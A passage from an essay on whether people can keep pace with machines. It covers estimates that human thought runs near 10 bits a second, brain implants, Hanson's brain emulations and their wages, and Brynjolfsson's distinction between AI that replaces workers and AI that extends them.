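### Ten bits a second

Even a perfect implant might not make a healthy person much faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for example, types about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

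People take in and give out information at similar rates, which suggests that the limit lies in the brain rather than in slow fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one takes in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, before starting to solve the cube.

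Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just use a telephone. Neuralink itself reports that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second, and that several of its participants have reached that range.

The exact number is disputable. Zheng and Meister's own list of measurements includes 39 bits a second for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. Paradromics, another maker of brain implants, argues that a person's movements, sampled ten times a second, carry about 465 bits a second. It points out that a pianist reads music, listens, interprets and works the pedals at once.

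But most of these movements don't involve separate decisions. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube, who makes one choice while their fingers, joints and sense of touch handle the details. The 10-bit estimate leaves those details out because they don't change the result. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Paradromics chief executive Matt Angle himself describes human perception and behaviour as staying below 50 bits a second. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second is over 200,000 times faster than even the 465-bit figure.

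A better objection is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies to do fixed tasks. Jiang accepts that the brain might hold a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured. An implant could also save time by guessing what a person is about to say. But the brain prepares many words that the person then decides against, so she would still have to confirm which ones she meant, which takes time and attention. An implant that also read the rejected words would reveal things about her that she had not chosen to share with the company or AI at the other end.

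Sending skills into the brain looks harder still. Jiang considers copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and past practice, so brain stimulation might speed up learning but couldn't replace it.

A low rate doesn't make a person useless to a machine, however. Ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 plans, and a single good choice can direct a year of work. But a person's choice helps only if it is better than the machine's, and a faster connection doesn't improve her judgement. Even with one, she would be too slow for anything that needs constant rapid decisions. Zheng and Meister expect that once the last human driver retires, engineers will rebuild roads for machines that think at kilobits a second, and people will have to stay off them.

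Kurzweil's proposal avoids this difficulty, since the additional layers would do the thinking as well as the communicating. But if they did a million times as much thinking as the original brain, it is unclear what the original brain would contribute. If its choices introduced more errors than they corrected, the combined mind would do better to ignore them. The person might feel far more intelligent, but whoever owned the computers would have great power over her.

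### Becoming software

The most radical proposal is to replace the brain with a computer. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines engineers scanning human brains in enough detail to run working models of them, which he calls "ems". An em would have the scanned person's memories and skills, but Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, which would raise 10 bits a second to 10,000. Ems would therefore remove the limit on speed that remains with teams and implants.

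It would also make workers as easy to copy as any other software. Suppose an hour of a lawyer's work sells for $100 and running an em of her for an hour costs $2. A firm can make another copy and charge $99, a rival can then charge $98, and the price keeps falling until it is close to $2. Hanson therefore expects em wages to fall to about subsistence level, which for an em is the cost of running it.

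Many people would refuse to let anyone copy them on such terms, but their refusal would not protect wages for long. If one capable lawyer agreed and her copies doubled every month, there would be 4,096 of them after a year. Hanson thinks most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen for being productive and willing to work nearly all the time. This is the kind of selection Hendrycks describes, but it is faster and more exact than in nature because a copied mind inherits everything the original had learned.

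Hanson doesn't regard this as a nightmare. He expects ems to find their lives worth living, as he says most people in history did even though they lived near subsistence. People who kept their bodies would lose their jobs, but he thinks the em economy might double every month or so, which could make those who owned shares or land rich. The rest would depend on charity or public support.

So copied humans would still have to compete, with copies of each other and for lower pay than the people they came from. They might also lose to AI, because an em has to run a model of a whole human brain, including parts the job doesn't use, while an AI needs only enough computing power to do the work. If an AI could do the lawyer's work for $0.20 an hour, her em could no longer earn the $2 it needs to keep running. The em would also depend on exactly the same resources as its rivals, whereas people are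 partly protected because they live on food.

Hanson assumes that emulation arrives before AI that can do most human jobs. As of late 2026, the opposite order looks far more likely. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and emulating it would take more than a wiring diagram. An advanced AI might solve these problems, but by then it would already have surpassed people.

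It is also unclear whether the person who was scanned would be the one keeping up. If the scan left her alive, she would be no faster than before and would have a new competitor with the same skills. If it destroyed her brain, whether she survived as an em would depend on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers disagree about.

### Replacing people or extending them

Teamwork is the only one of the three proposals available to most people now, and whether it lasts depends partly on what developers build. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguishes machines that replace people from machines that extend what people can do. A worker loses her power to demand a share of the gains if a machine imitates her and makes her unnecessary, but she keeps it if the machine lets her do something new, because the firm still needs her.

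Brynjolfsson also argues that extension creates more wealth in the long run. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had pottery and tunics without effort, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because nobody in Greece was making those yet.

An employer may still prefer to replace people. Suppose a worker brings in $50 an hour and costs $44, including payroll tax. A machine that replaces her for $10 an hour saves the firm $34. A $10 tool that doubles her output brings in another $50, a gain of $40, if customers buy all the extra output at the old price. If they buy only half of it, the gain is $15. Giving workers better tools therefore pays best where customers want much more of a product, and replacing workers pays best where customers already have nearly enough. Replacement also becomes more attractive if the worker uses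 her increased value to the firm to ask for higher pay.

Workers have good reason to want tools that extend what they can do, while most buyers care mainly about price and quality. Developers can test whether a machine matches a person at an existing task, as Turing's test does, more easily than whether people will use it to do something new. Many governments that rely on taxing wages tax them more heavily than machinery, which encourages businesses to replace workers and so reduces the governments' own revenue. Brynjolfsson thinks that businesses, engineers and policymakers all have too much incentive to replace people, and he wants governments to correct the balance.

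The distinction between extending people's abilities and replacing them is less clear in practice than in theory. A word processor can extend one typist's abilities and replace another typist. AI's role in a job can also change gradually from one to the other. At the company that He and colleagues studied, programmers at first wrote nearly all the pull requests, but by April 2026 AI was writing most of them and reviewing a larger share than people were.

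If machines did everything better, no tool could make a person's skill useful for work a machine could do alone. Machines could still help her achieve more than she could unaided. A submarine that can survey the sea floor without a passenger, for example, can still carry someone who wants to see it. A post on a Scientific American blog, written in the week AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, also uses diving as a comparison. The deepest anyone had swum without equipment was 331 feet, divers with fins and weights had gone more than twice as deep, and people in machines had reached the bottom of the ocean. The post predicts that specialised machines will win at any well-defined task, but gives people's habit of changing their goals as a reason for hope.
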